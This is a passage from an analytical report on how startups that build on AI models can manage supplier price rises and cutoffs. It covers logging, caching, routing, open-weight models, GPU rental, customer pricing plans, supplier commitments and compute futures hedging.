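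SaaStr reports that 84% of the surveyed companies that charge by consumption pass on at least part of their model costs, and 15% absorb all of them. But only 42% of the companies in the survey charge by consumption, so about a third of the total pass costs on in this way. Passing costs on also takes time when customers have annual contracts, and it works poorly against a competitor with a smaller *m*. For example, a rise in OpenAI's prices would affect a company that buys from OpenAI more than a competitor that runs an open-weight model on cheap chips.

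The objection fails most clearly when the supplier sells a competing product. Suppose the company that supplies the example startup's model also offers an assistant for $200 a month. When the supplier doubles its API price, the API fee the startup pays for each customer rises from $60 to $120. The supplier's own assistant costs no more to run, because the supplier pays for chips and not for its own API. The supplier can keep its price at $200, so the startup must either charge 30% more than its competitor or give up half its margin.

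For years, Cursor has bought models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all of which sell their own coding tools. Tunguz argues that this squeezes Cursor's margins. The suppliers' subscriptions are hard to compete with. The Decoder cites a Forbes report that a developer on Anthropic's $200-a-month Claude Code plan could use about $5,000 of computing power a month, up from $2,000 the year before. According to *AI costs spike as subscriptions hit pricing wall* (Morales, 2026), OpenAI's $200 subscription could be worth even more, as much as $14,000 at API prices.

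These figures are the most a subscriber could use, and typical subscribers use far less. API prices are also well above the cost of serving, at least at Anthropic, so the figures overstate what suppliers lose on heavy users. But a startup's cost is the API price. At list prices, a startup matching the full usage allowed by the Claude Code plan would spend up to 25 times what the customer pays Anthropic.

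Suppliers also have reasons not to squeeze the startups that buy from them. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from customers who pay by usage, and they can take their spending elsewhere, as Spellbook did after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. The risk is greatest when a supplier expects to earn more from its own competing product than it would lose in API sales.

### Losing access altogether

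A supplier that competes with a startup can also stop selling to it. On August 28, 2026, two weeks after SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor, OpenAI announced that it would stop providing models to the coding tool on November 12 and would give it no new ones in the meantime, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. OpenAI said it could not be sure that SpaceX would follow its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts with it.

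The market research firm IDC (2026) wrote that, whatever the motive, the decision turned access to models into a means of competing and strengthened OpenAI's own coding tool, Codex, by removing a leading alternative. Within hours, Anthropic took the opposite approach. Shah and Kalia report in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* that Anthropic planned to add computing power for Claude models in Cursor, although Claude Code competes with Cursor.

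OpenAI extended the November deadline when it arrived, and on December 2 the two companies announced a new agreement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* that the tool, which SpaceX has renamed Grok Build, now offers the whole GPT-6 family. The agreement also adds protections covering how SpaceX can use OpenAI's models and their output.

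Cursor was better placed to lose a supplier than most startups. It had its own models, other suppliers and a wealthy owner, and it estimated that OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of its user traffic. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in the tool by paying OpenAI directly at standard prices. The stress test multiplies prices, so it can't measure the loss of a model that is no longer for sale. That exposure depends on how much of the startup's revenue relies on each supplier's models and how quickly it could replace them. OpenAI gave Cursor 76 days' notice, the longest their contract allowed. The example startup spends 40% of its model budget on models with no tested substitute, and it would have had to find, test and install replacements for them in that time.

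## Cutting exposure by switching models, using fewer tokens or renting hardware

The example startup pays $60,000 a month for models and has no tested substitute for $24,000 of that. It can reduce both figures without charging customers more. A small team should start with changes that take a few days and are easy to undo, and leave renting hardware until last.

### Log spending by token type and by task

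A supplier's invoice lists the cost of each model but not which feature or customer caused it, so the startup's own software has to record that for every request. It should also record the model, the number of fresh input, cache-read, cache-write and output tokens, any retries, and whether the result was usable. A startup might find that it spends $36,000 a month on an agent that drafts reports, $15,000 on answering questions in a chat window and $9,000 on sorting customers' documents overnight, each of which needs a different remedy.

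The startup can use these records to compare models by cost per successful task, as CodeReport Global's *LLM API Prices Fell 80%* (2026) recommends. *MAESTRO* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 nano cost an average of $0.043 per task, compared with $0.033 for the larger GPT-5 mini. It also found that stronger models often finish in fewer rounds.

The log can also be wrong. *Silent and Costly* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 120 caching faults that developers had fixed in ten popular open-source agents. In 23 of them, the cache worked but the agent miscounted the cached tokens. A startup can catch such errors by pricing its log at the supplier's rates each month and comparing the total with the invoice.

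### Cut waste before changing models

Suppliers charge the low cache-read rate only for text that exactly matches the beginning of an earlier request. Everything after the first difference counts as fresh input, so fixed instructions belong at the start of a prompt and variable details at the end. PrivateGPT, a tool for asking questions about private documents, once put the exact time at the start of its prompts, so no two requests matched. Its developers fixed this by including only the date. On Opus 5.5, the same mistake would raise the cost of the 60-call agent job from $2.07 to $19.56.

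*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar et al., 2026) tested prompt caching in more than 500 sessions of a research agent with 10,000 tokens of instructions. Compared with sessions where a random string at the start of the prompt blocked the cache, caching cut costs by 79–81% on GPT-5.2 and 78–79% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by only 28–41% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers filled the cache before each test and recorded that cost separately, so a startup whose sessions are too far apart to share a cache would save less.

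Of the 120 caching faults that Zhang and colleagues studied, 108 produced no error message, and the usual result was a correct answer at a higher price. Their sample includes only faults that someone noticed. If the share of input that comes from the cache drops after a software update, the update has probably changed the start of the prompt.

Giving the agent less to read also saves money. In the 60-call job on Opus 5.5, halving the 20,000 tokens of starting context lowers the cost by 8%. Halving the 1,500 tokens that tools return after each call lowers it by 21%, partly because the agent re-reads each result on every later call.

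The agent should trim these results before they enter the conversation history. Deleting the first 20,000 tokens of a 120,000-token history saves $0.004 on each later call, but the supplier then has to process the other 100,000 tokens again, which costs an extra $0.38. The deletion saves money only after 95 more calls. A similar fault in OpenClaw removed old images from the history after three turns, which forced it to rebuild the cache.

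The startup can send its overnight sorting through the suppliers' half-price batch tiers, which cuts the cost from $9,000 to $4,500. Batches suit work that needs one request per item, because an agent that makes 60 calls in sequence would have to wait for 60 batches.

Reasoning is the riskiest thing to cut, because it affects quality. The team can lower the effort setting for one kind of task at a time and cap the number of output tokens. If the cap is too low, the model runs out of tokens before it answers, and the startup pays for the reasoning and then for a retry. A growing share of replies that end exactly at the cap suggests it is too low.

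### Test substitutes on the startup's own work

Since benchmark scores are only a rough guide to paid work, the startup needs its own test set. The team can take about 200 past jobs from the log, remove customers' private details and write down what would count as an acceptable result for each. Software can check some results, such as whether an extracted date is right, but people have to judge the rest.

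If a substitute model passes 90% of 200 jobs, its true pass rate is probably within about 4 percentage points of that. With 50 jobs the margin is about 8 points, which is too wide to rule out a noticeably worse model. Running 200 jobs like the 60-call example on GPT-6.1 Sol would cost about $208. If a person has to judge 30 of the results at ten minutes each, the checking takes five hours, so the team can decide within a day.

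A substitute model often does worse than it could on the first trial because the team has spent months adjusting its prompts to the old model. If most failures are of one kind, such as answers in the wrong format, the prompt is probably the cause, while varied mistakes suggest the model isn't good enough. The team should adapt the prompt using jobs that aren't in the test, since a prompt adjusted to the test jobs would do better on them than on new work.

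Switching models can also turn off caching. The most common fault in Zhang and colleagues' sample, found in 37 of 120 cases, was code that allowed caching only for model names it recognized. The coding agent Cline stopped caching for a Gemini model after the model's name changed. A trial of a new model should therefore measure the cost per job as well as the pass rate.

A tested substitute protects the startup even if it never switches. If the tests find substitutes for half of the $24,000, doubling prices on the other half would lower the gross margin to 54% instead of 48%.

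Quality can drop unnoticed later, for example when a supplier updates a model or a colleague edits a prompt. To catch this, the team can rerun the test set each month and grade a sample of live work. Customers who redo a request or heavily edit the result are an early sign of trouble.

### Send easy work to cheap models

Once the startup knows which tasks a cheap model can handle, it can route requests, sending each to the cheapest model that does the job well enough. The simplest method is a rule, such as sending all document sorting to a small model. Rules are easy to check, but they send easy and hard requests of the same kind to the same model.

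A classifier predicts how hard a request is before any model runs. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) restates the results of RouteLLM, a classifier that chose between GPT-4 and the much cheaper Mixtral 8x7B. RouteLLM cut costs by a factor of 3.66 on a conversation test while keeping about 95% of GPT-4's score. On school mathematics, it cut costs by a factor of only 1.49 and kept 87% of the score.

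*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared routers on ten datasets and 13 leading models. The best routers matched the accuracy of GPT-5, the strongest single model, at up to 31.7% lower cost. Several others could not match GPT-5's accuracy however much they spent. OpenRouter's automatic router scored 24.7% below GPT-5, although it chose from its own list of models, so the comparison isn't exact. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that a perfect router would save 85% on average while matching the best model's quality, which suggests current routers capture well under half of the possible saving.

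In a cascade, the startup tries a cheap model first and switches to an expensive one if that fails. *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (Zhou, Sviridov et al., 2026) tested this on 466 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GLM-4.7-Flash, with 30 billion parameters, tried each task first. If it failed or ran out of time, GLM-4.7, with 355 billion, started the task over. The cascade solved as many tasks as the large model alone and used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours, with savings of up to 33% on easy tasks. A classifier that knew each task's difficulty in advance would have saved 17.9%.

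Zhou and colleagues calculated these savings from recorded runs in which each model tried each task once, without running the cascade itself. Customers would wait longer whenever a task started over. This benchmark uses software tests to check whether a repair works, but a startup that drafts letters has no such test and needs another way to spot a bad first attempt.

A cascade usually needs only two models. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) tested cascades built from a pool of eight models on five benchmarks. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget, and allowing more than two models added at most 0.43 points. One reason is that a question that is hard for one model is often hard for the next, so the startup pays for another wrong answer.

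A simple formula shows when escalation costs more than it saves. Let *c* be the cost of the cheap attempt, *C* the cost of the expensive one and *p* the share of jobs that the cheap model finishes:

Average cost per job = *c* + (1 − *p*) × *C*

This is lower than *C* only if *p* is greater than *c*/*C*. The 60-call job costs $1.04 on GPT-6.1 Sol and $2.07 on Opus 5.5, so Sol has to finish more than half of the jobs to save money. If it finishes 60%, the average cost is $1.87, a saving of 10%. If it finishes 40%, the average is $2.28, which is 10% more than using Opus for everything. If checking each first attempt costs $0.30, the saving at 60% disappears. GPT-6 Luna costs about $0.07 for the same job, so it would have to finish only about 4%.

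Many cascades escalate a query to the expensive model when the cheap model's confidence score is low. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that an unreliable score either escalates too many easy queries, which wastes the saving, or keeps hard ones on the cheap model, which lowers quality with no visible sign. The team can check for this by sending a few percent of the queries the cheap model answered to the expensive model too and comparing the answers.

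Switching models in the middle of a job loses the cached context. Halfway through the 60-call job, the context is 80,000 tokens long. Sending one call to GPT-6.1 Sol then costs about $0.165, because Sol has to read the whole context as fresh input. The same call to Opus 5.5, which has most of the context in its cache, costs $0.034. Startups should usually send a whole job to one model.

Routing individual steps can work when the second model is very cheap. The same call on GPT-6 Luna would cost less than a cent. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes agents that use a small model to operate a computer and call a larger one only when needed. Pairing an 8-billion-parameter model with Kimi K2.5 cut the cost per task by 61.4%, to $0.051, and the pair succeeded on 58.2% of tasks. The success rate depended much more on the large model than on the small one,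 so a startup should choose the large model for quality and the small one for price.

Suppose the example startup halves the tool results its report agent reads, moves its sorting to the batch tier and saves 31.7% on chat through routing. Its bill would fall from $60,000 to about $43,200. Model prices would then have to rise to 4.2 times their current level to erase its margin, instead of 3 times. The routing figure is the best that Li and colleagues measured, so a first attempt would probably save less.

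### Use open-weight models from several hosts

Moving to an open-weight model can save far more. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that businesses paid an average of $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones, citing a survey of 400 US decision-makers by the venture firm Menlo Ventures. Part of that gap exists because businesses use closed models for harder work.

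Lindy, a San Francisco AI company with 25 employees, was spending more on APIs than on payroll when it switched from Claude to DeepSeek V4 in June. 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026) reports that the switch cut its model costs by about 95%, with the same success rate and slightly slower replies. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase made the Chinese models GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the default for its engineers and moved routine work such as code review to them. Its AI spending fell by almost half while its token use kept growing. In another statement, which Tunguz quotes, Coinbase said only that routing had kept some costs "roughly flat." Both companies reported their own results, and failed switches rarely make the news.

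If a host raises its price, the startup can move to another host of the same model without rewriting its prompts. But some hosts run the model at lower precision, which can make its answers worse. The startup should run its test set on each host, record which host served each request and compare the pass rates. Each host also has its own cache, so a startup that switches hosts during a job pays the full input rate for the whole history.

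Legal limits are harder to work around. Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government systems in early 2025, and a startup that sells to public agencies or banks may find similar rules in its contracts. Using an American host keeps customers' data out of China, but doesn't help if the contract bans the model itself. A startup should ask customers about such bans before it switches, or it may first learn of them in a security review. Using several open models offers little protection, since 89% of US businesses' spending on open models goes to Chinese ones. Meta's Llama, the most used Western family, gets 7%.

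### How many firms have switched

Few businesses have moved to open-source or Chinese models. In August 2026, 3.6% of businesses on Ramp used them, or 6.4% of those that spent money on AI, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*. Among businesses that spent money on AI, the share was 4.5% in January and 6.1% in July, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026), so it is growing slowly. Ramp counts customers of platforms that also sell closed models, so the true share is probably lower.

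In Menlo's September survey, open models took 4% of what US companies spent on models. The survey also gives their share as 19%, up from 11% a year earlier. The two figures agree if the 19% is a share of tokens. At $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for the rest, 19% of the tokens would account for about 4% of the spending.

Developers who call models from their own software have moved much further toward open-weight models. These models handled 36% of the tokens passing through Vercel's gateway in July and accounted for nearly 9% of the spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume cost per token falls*. By September they had more than 70% of the tokens and almost a quarter of the spending, according to CodeReport Global. A few heavy users could account for much of that volume. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise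 AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran an open-weight model in June.

Most businesses stay with their supplier partly because they can save money without leaving. Kharazian told Roytburg that companies were increasingly using OpenAI's Terra and Anthropic's Sonnet, mid-priced models that perform well. Switching to them lowers a startup's bill but doesn't protect it from a price rise or cutoff by the same supplier.

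### Rent chips last

Renting chips replaces a price per token with a fixed monthly cost, so it saves money only above a certain volume. H200 rents rose from $6.53 to $6.88 an hour in late November. Renting an eight-chip server for a full month costs about $38,100 at the old rate and $40,200 at the new one. If an API charges $1 per million tokens, a startup would have to process about 38 billion tokens a month to break even at the old rate, or about 14,500 a second around the clock. The table uses the new rate.

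| API price per million tokens | Tokens per month to break even | Per second, around the clock | Per second, if customers are active 50 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 40 billion | 15,300 | 51,400 |
| $0.50 | 80 billion | 30,600 | 102,700 |
| $0.13 | 309 billion | 117,600 | 395,000 |

Startups can rent servers to run open-weight models but not Opus, so the relevant comparison is with a host's API price for the same open-weight model. DeepSeek's eight-chip servers each handled 73,700 tokens a second when reading input and 14,800 when writing output. At the $0.13 average price for open models, such a server would lose money even if it read input around the clock. At $1 it could break even, provided the work was mostly input and came in steadily. Most startups' customers work similar hours, so the startups' rented chips would sit idle at night and on weekends.

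These figures exclude the labor of keeping the server running. If that takes $10,000 a month of an engineer's time, the break-even volume rises by a quarter. Very low advertised rents can also mislead. On December 3, the price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index (Spot & On-Demand)* listed an H200 at $0.50 an hour, 86% below the median. That was for a single chip on a community cloud, which could be useful for trying out a small model, but its price is no basis for estimating the cost of an eight-chip server.

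Renting hardware makes most sense for a startup that has steady work and has trained a model further on its own data, because there may be no host that offers that model at shared-hardware prices. Few companies are in that position. In the Menlo survey, 10% of AI developers trained models further on their own data, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of those relied on outside partners.

A startup that rents hardware is exposed to changes in GPU rents instead of token prices. The same eight chips would have cost about $45,400 a month at the peak rent of November 11. A long contract would remove that risk, but the startup would keep paying the agreed rent even if token prices fell. The average price businesses paid halved in 2026, and if the API price did the same, the startup would need to process twice as many tokens to justify the same server.

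## Setting customer prices and supplier contracts that survive a price rise

Even after a startup moves its easy work to cheaper models, its customer pricing and supplier contracts determine who pays if model prices rise. If it promises customers a fixed price for a year but its supplier can change rates next month, the startup pays for any increase until the year ends.

### Five ways to charge the same customer

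Each customer of the example startup pays $200 a month and costs it $60 in model fees and $20 in other service costs, which leaves $120. Suppose the customer normally asks for 100 reports a month, at $0.60 each in model fees. The startup could collect the same $200 in any of these ways:

- A flat fee of $200 for as many reports as the customer wants.
- A flat fee of $200 with a cap of 200 reports.
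- A $200 plan that includes credits for $100 of model use at the supplier's list rates, with extra credits sold at cost.
- A metered charge of $2 per report.
- A charge of $2.50 for each report the customer accepts, if customers accept 80% of them.

The table shows what happens if this customer's use triples, if model prices double, and if both happen in the same month. The other service costs stay at $20.

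| Plan | Customer's bill if use triples | Startup keeps if use triples | Startup keeps if model prices double | Startup keeps if both happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | $200 | $0 | $60 | −$180 |
| Flat fee with cap | $200 | $60 | $60 | −$60 |
| Credits at list rates | $280 | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| Metered | $600 | $400 | $60 | $220 |
| Per accepted report | $600 | $400 | $60 | $220 |

With a flat fee, the startup bears all the risk. A cap limits what one heavy user can cost, but the startup still pays the higher model price on every report below the cap. Metering charges customers for extra use but doesn't pass on a higher model price unless the contract lets the startup change its $2 rate. The $400 is also an upper limit, because a customer facing a $600 bill would probably ask for fewer reports.

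Credits tied to list rates are the only plan here that sets a minimum for the startup's profit, but the customer pays for it. If use triples and prices double at the same time, the customer's bill rises from $200 to $460, and some customers would leave.

Unlike the other plans, charging per result means the startup earns less when customers accept fewer reports. If the share of accepted reports drops from 80% to 60%, perhaps after a supplier updates its model, the startup keeps $70 in an ordinary month instead of $120. This plan also needs a definition of "accepted" that neither side can dispute later.

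A startup can keep its pricing simple and limit its risk with an adjustment clause, which lets it raise prices partway through a contract if its supplier does. If model prices doubled, giving every customer 60 days' notice of an increase would limit the example startup's extra cost to $120,000, compared with about $360,000 under annual contracts without the clause. Customers will accept the clause more readily if it also lowers their price when model prices fall. A company like the payroll firm in the earlier comparison, which spends 3% of its revenue on model fees, can charge a flat fee without such protections.

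### Cursor, summer 2025

The coding tool Cursor charged individuals $20 a month for its Pro plan. Until June 2025 the plan included 500 requests to other companies' models, and a request to one of Anthropic's Sonnet models counted as two. Willison (2025), in *Cursor*, quotes the company's explanation that this stopped working because newer models took on longer tasks and could spend more tokens on each request. Most users' costs had stayed fairly constant, so the hardest requests caused the problem.

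The old plan worked out to 250 Sonnet requests for $20, or 8 cents each. The 60-call agent job would have cost about $2.24 at Anthropic's Sonnet rates at the time. If every request had been that large, a subscriber could have used about $560 worth of Claude a month for $20.

On June 16 Cursor replaced the request limit with a limit on computing and introduced a $200 plan with 20 times the usage. It kept the word "unlimited" but applied it only to Auto mode, where Cursor picks the model. Subscribers who picked a model themselves used up their allowance, and according to Dataconomy, some who had not set a spending cap received unexpected charges. One wrote on July 3 that Cursor had billed $71 for one day of Claude Sonnet 4.

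In the forum thread *Clarifying June 16 Pro Changes*, one user reported an unexpected deduction of $40 to $60, and another had gone from about 21 requests a day to perhaps three. A subscriber who had paid for a year complained on Cursor's forum that the company now offered only $20 of use a month, and that users couldn't see how much remained of their other limits. The thread *Pro Plan Rate Limit Transparency Issues* called "unlimited" false advertising.

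Cursor rewrote its announcement and pricing page on June 30, two weeks after the change, and apologized on July 4, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Addresses Pricing Confusion With Apology, Refunds, and New Transparency Measures*. Cursor (2025) offered full refunds of unexpected charges made from June 16 to July 4. It also explained that the plan included unlimited use of Auto and its code-completion feature and $20 of frontier-model use at API prices, with further use available at cost. It later added a usage dashboard and spending alerts.

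Judging by Cursor's revenue at the end of 2025, the anger did little lasting harm to its sales, but its gross margin was still negative in the quarter ending in January 2026. This was probably partly because Cursor had left its team plans unchanged and could not bill anyone for extra use of the unlimited Auto mode.

### GitHub Copilot, June 2026

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, faced the same problem with its coding assistant Copilot. Subscribers had a monthly allowance of "premium requests", and a quick question could cost the user as much as a coding session lasting hours (GitHub, 2026). GitHub had been absorbing much of the extra cost of the long sessions. Neowin's *It's official* (2026) reports that Microsoft paused new sign-ups for the individual paid and student plans in the week before GitHub announced a change.

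On April 27, 2026, GitHub announced that Copilot would bill by token use from June 1, giving customers 35 days' notice. Monthly fees stayed the same, and each plan included credits equal to its fee. GitHub deducts credits at each model's published API rates.

| Plan | Monthly fee | Included credits, June to August | Included credits from September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Pro+ | $39 | $39 | $39 |
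| Business, per user | $19 | $30 | $19 |
| Enterprise, per user | $39 | $70 | $39 |

GitHub promised a preview bill in early May to show customers what their current usage would cost. Companies could pool credits across their staff and set budgets for the whole company, a department or one person. Once the pool ran out, they could pay published rates for more usage or stop. Simple code completions still didn't use credits.

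Some customers still lost out. GitHub stopped letting people who ran out of requests continue on a cheaper model. Automated code reviews began to draw on two allowances, because GitHub also charges for the server minutes they use. Annual subscribers kept their request-based plan until it expired, but their contract fixed the fee and not how much usage it bought, so GitHub could count each use of a model as more requests from June 1.

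Because credits follow API rates, suppliers' price changes now affect Copilot customers directly. At the rates for Anthropic's Opus models, the $30 of credits customers got during the summer promotion covered eight 60-call jobs. When the promotion ended, the credits fell to $19, which covered five. Three weeks later Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and at its lower rates $19 covers nine. If the old rates returned, $19 would cover only five again, without any announcement from GitHub.

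### What notice and caps change

Both companies kept the monthly fee and reduced what heavy users got for it, so the price alone doesn't explain the reaction to Cursor's change. Forum threads attract the angriest customers, but their complaints were specific. Cursor had called limited usage "unlimited", applied the change immediately, even to people who had paid for a year, and let charges accumulate by default.

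A spending cap that was on by default would have prevented the worst of this. The subscriber with the $71 bill would have lost access to Sonnet for a while and paid nothing extra, and Cursor would have had far fewer refunds to make. A month's notice with a preview bill would not have restored anyone's old allowance, but it would have let heavy users discover how much they were using and choose between paying more and leaving.

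Breaking a promise to annual customers does the most damage because they have already paid. A startup that sells annual plans can define the allowance in the contract, in dollars of model use or in finished jobs, and state whether the allowance can change during the year, so that both sides know what the startup owes.

### What a small buyer can get from a supplier

A startup that buys at published rates has little control over them. Its best protection is to promise customers a price for no longer than its supplier promises one. If the supplier gives 30 days' notice of a rise and the startup owes its customers 60, the startup has to cover the increase for a month. For the example company, that would cost $60,000 if prices doubled.

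Buyers of any size can get the batch, cache and promotional discounts. A large cloud platform can also retire a model later than its developer does, as happened with Haiku 3.5, and nobody can withdraw an open-weight model.

Volume discounts and reserved capacity, which guarantees a buyer a share of the supplier's chips, go mainly to large customers. Axios' *Wall Street wants to trade AI compute like oil* (2026) reports that AI companies have so far secured both supply and price by buying far in advance. Doing so on the terms of the spring shortage would tie up a large part of the example startup's $3 million in the bank.

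Large customers can also negotiate how a contract ends, though Cursor's contract still let OpenAI cancel after Cursor was sold to SpaceX. A founder who hopes to sell the company should check its supplier contracts for a similar clause before a buyer's lawyers review them.

### When a discount loses money

Suppose the example startup spends $60,000 a month at list prices, and its supplier offers 20% off in return for a one-year commitment. The startup agrees to buy the same volume for $48,000 a month, expecting to save $144,000 over the year. If the list price then falls by half, the startup still owes $48,000 a month for usage that would cost $30,000 without the commitment.

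| List price halves | Cost without the commitment | Cost with it | Result of committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 3 months | $450,000 | $576,000 | Loses $126,000 |
| After 6 months | $540,000 | $576,000 | Loses $36,000 |
| After 9 months | $630,000 | $576,000 | Saves $54,000 |
| Not during the year | $720,000 | $576,000 | Saves $144,000 |

Before the cut the startup saves $12,000 a month, and afterward it overpays by $18,000 a month, so the commitment breaks even if the cut comes exactly 7.2 months in. For a discount *d* and a price cut *f*, both as shares of the original price, a one-year commitment loses money if the cut comes before month 12 × (1 − *d*/*f*). If the cut is smaller than the discount, the commitment saves money whenever the cut comes.

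Prices could realistically halve within the year. The 60-call job became 73% cheaper on OpenAI's Sol models in about three months in 2026, but only for buyers who moved to newer models, so a commitment to one named model would have been the worst kind to hold.

A commitment often doesn't protect the buyer from a price rise, though many buyers would expect it to. If the contract gives 20% off the list price at the time of use, a doubling of that price leaves the startup paying 60% more than the original list price. Only a contract that fixes the rate per token protects it. With fixed rates, a doubling after three months would have made the same commitment worth $684,000.

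The most important terms are a fixed rate in dollars per token, the right to pay the list price whenever it is lower, and coverage of the supplier's later models. If the commitment is a sum of money, any unused part should carry over to the next year. A small buyer may get none of these terms, in which case it can commit to only part of its spending. By committing half of its volume instead of all of it, the example startup cuts its loss from $126,000 to $63,000 if prices halve after three months, but also cuts its savings from $144,000 to $72,000 if they don't fall.

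### Hedging with contracts on GPU rents

Airlines protect themselves against expensive fuel with futures, which are contracts that set a price now for a later date. The buyer gains if the market price ends above the contract price and loses if it ends below, which offsets the change in its fuel bill. Several exchanges want to offer similar contracts for computing power.

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) set out the contracts' terms in August. Each contract covers 730 hours of renting one chip, about a month, and pays out in cash according to an index of H100 or B200 rental prices published by Silicon Data. Buyers could trade contracts for each of the next 36 months. CME planned to start trading on October 5 if its regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), allowed it.

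In August the CFTC asked for public comment on compute derivatives but proposed no new rules (Larsen, Littman and colleagues, 2026, *Great Question. Let's Break It Down*). By September CME knew it would miss its date (The Information, *Wall Street's GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC*). The CFTC extended its review to November 9, citing "novel or complex issues" (EconoTimes, 2026, *Hyperliquid Policy Center Urges CFTC to Permit AI Compute Futures*). On November 18 other exchanges, including Nodal and Architect, were still seeking approval (Srinivasan, 2026, *Compute Desk raises $45m to build clearing infrastructure for compute futures*).

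Smaller contracts already trade on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on yes-or-no questions. It lists bets on the rents of five chips and settles them on Ornn's index. Roberts (2026), in *Kalshi's CEO is racing to build a futures market*, reports that on August 6 a contract that would pay $1 if the H200's average rent for the month came in above $5 cost 30 cents. To gain $10,000 from that outcome, a startup would have needed about 14,300 contracts costing $4,300, and it would have lost all of that money if rents stayed lower. An order of that size, nearly 3% of all the GPU contracts open on Kalshi in July, could have moved the price.

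Roberts also cites the research firm Allium, which found that a contract's price two days before closing was typically about 10% away from its final price. Allium concluded that the contracts weren't ready for serious hedging.

Ornn itself arranges private deals. Axios reports that it operates under a *de minimis* exemption, which covers dealers with little business, while larger firms wait for approval. US law generally restricts private swaps to companies with more than $10 million in assets, or more than $1 million in net worth if they are hedging a business risk. The example startup might qualify, but a company a few months from running out of cash might not.

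### Would a GPU-rent hedge have worked in 2026?

In the spring it would have helped, because rents and token prices both rose. But from late August to late November, B200 rents rose 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%.

Suppose the example startup, buying only from Anthropic, had been able to use contracts the size of CME's in late August to hedge a $60,000 monthly bill. If rents were at Ornn's reading of $9.07 an hour in late November, they were near $6.13 in late August, when 13 contracts would have covered about $58,000 of rent. By late November the contracts would have gained about $27,900, and the bill would have fallen by $29,400. The startup would have benefited from both, but the contracts would not have offset a rise in its bill, because the bill fell while rents rose.

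In the opposite case, where rents fall and the token bill rises, the startup would lose money on both. Suppose it buys nine contracts at $9.07, then new data centers open and rents fall by a third, while its supplier ends a promotion and the bill rises by a quarter. The startup would lose about $19,900 on the contracts and pay $15,000 more for tokens.

The mismatch has a cause besides bad timing. Galaxy's *Inference Market (and Micro) Structure* argues that falling token prices can raise rents for older chips such as the H100, because customers who move to cheaper open models spend the savings on more tokens, and the extra use pushes rents up. noblefx's *AI Inference Hedging Infrastructure* makes the related objection that nearly all the new contracts cover the cost of computing power, not the price of a model's output.

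GPU-rent contracts suit companies whose costs are GPU rents, such as hosts of open-weight models and the few startups that rent their own servers. Even these companies need a contract that matches the chips they use. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* warns that a hedge can fail if its index doesn't track the capacity a customer uses. CME proposed no contracts for the H200 or the newest Blackwell chips.

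### Hedging with token-price indices

A contract on token prices sounds closer to what a startup needs, and indices for one already exist. Salas's *LLM Token Expenditure Index* describes Silicon Data's index as a spending-weighted average of more than 400 models. Ornn publishes separate daily effective prices for OpenAI and Anthropic. The Innermost Loop's *The First Frontier AI Token Price Index*, written by an adviser to Ornn, recommends them to companies budgeting for AI. In October the Hyperliquid Policy Center, an advocacy group, asked the CFTC to permit contracts on token prices as well as on rents, but the CFTC's consultation has not authorized any.

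Such a contract could still have failed to protect a startup in 2026. Enterprise DNA's *LLM token prices have fallen almost 60% since May* reports that Silicon Data's index fell from about $2.07 at its May peak to $0.97 on August 31, a drop of 53%. Part of the drop came from buyers moving to cheaper models, while Anthropic's list price for Opus stayed the same.

Suppose the example startup ran all its work on Opus and had used futures to lock in May's index level for one month's bill of $60,000. The index fell over the summer but Opus prices didn't change, so by the end of August the startup would have lost about $31,900 on the contract while still paying Anthropic the same as before. Futures buyers also have to add cash as the price falls. If the startup had protected a full year of bills and the later months' contracts had fallen as far as the index, it would have had to find about $383,000,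 or 13% of its cash, over the summer.
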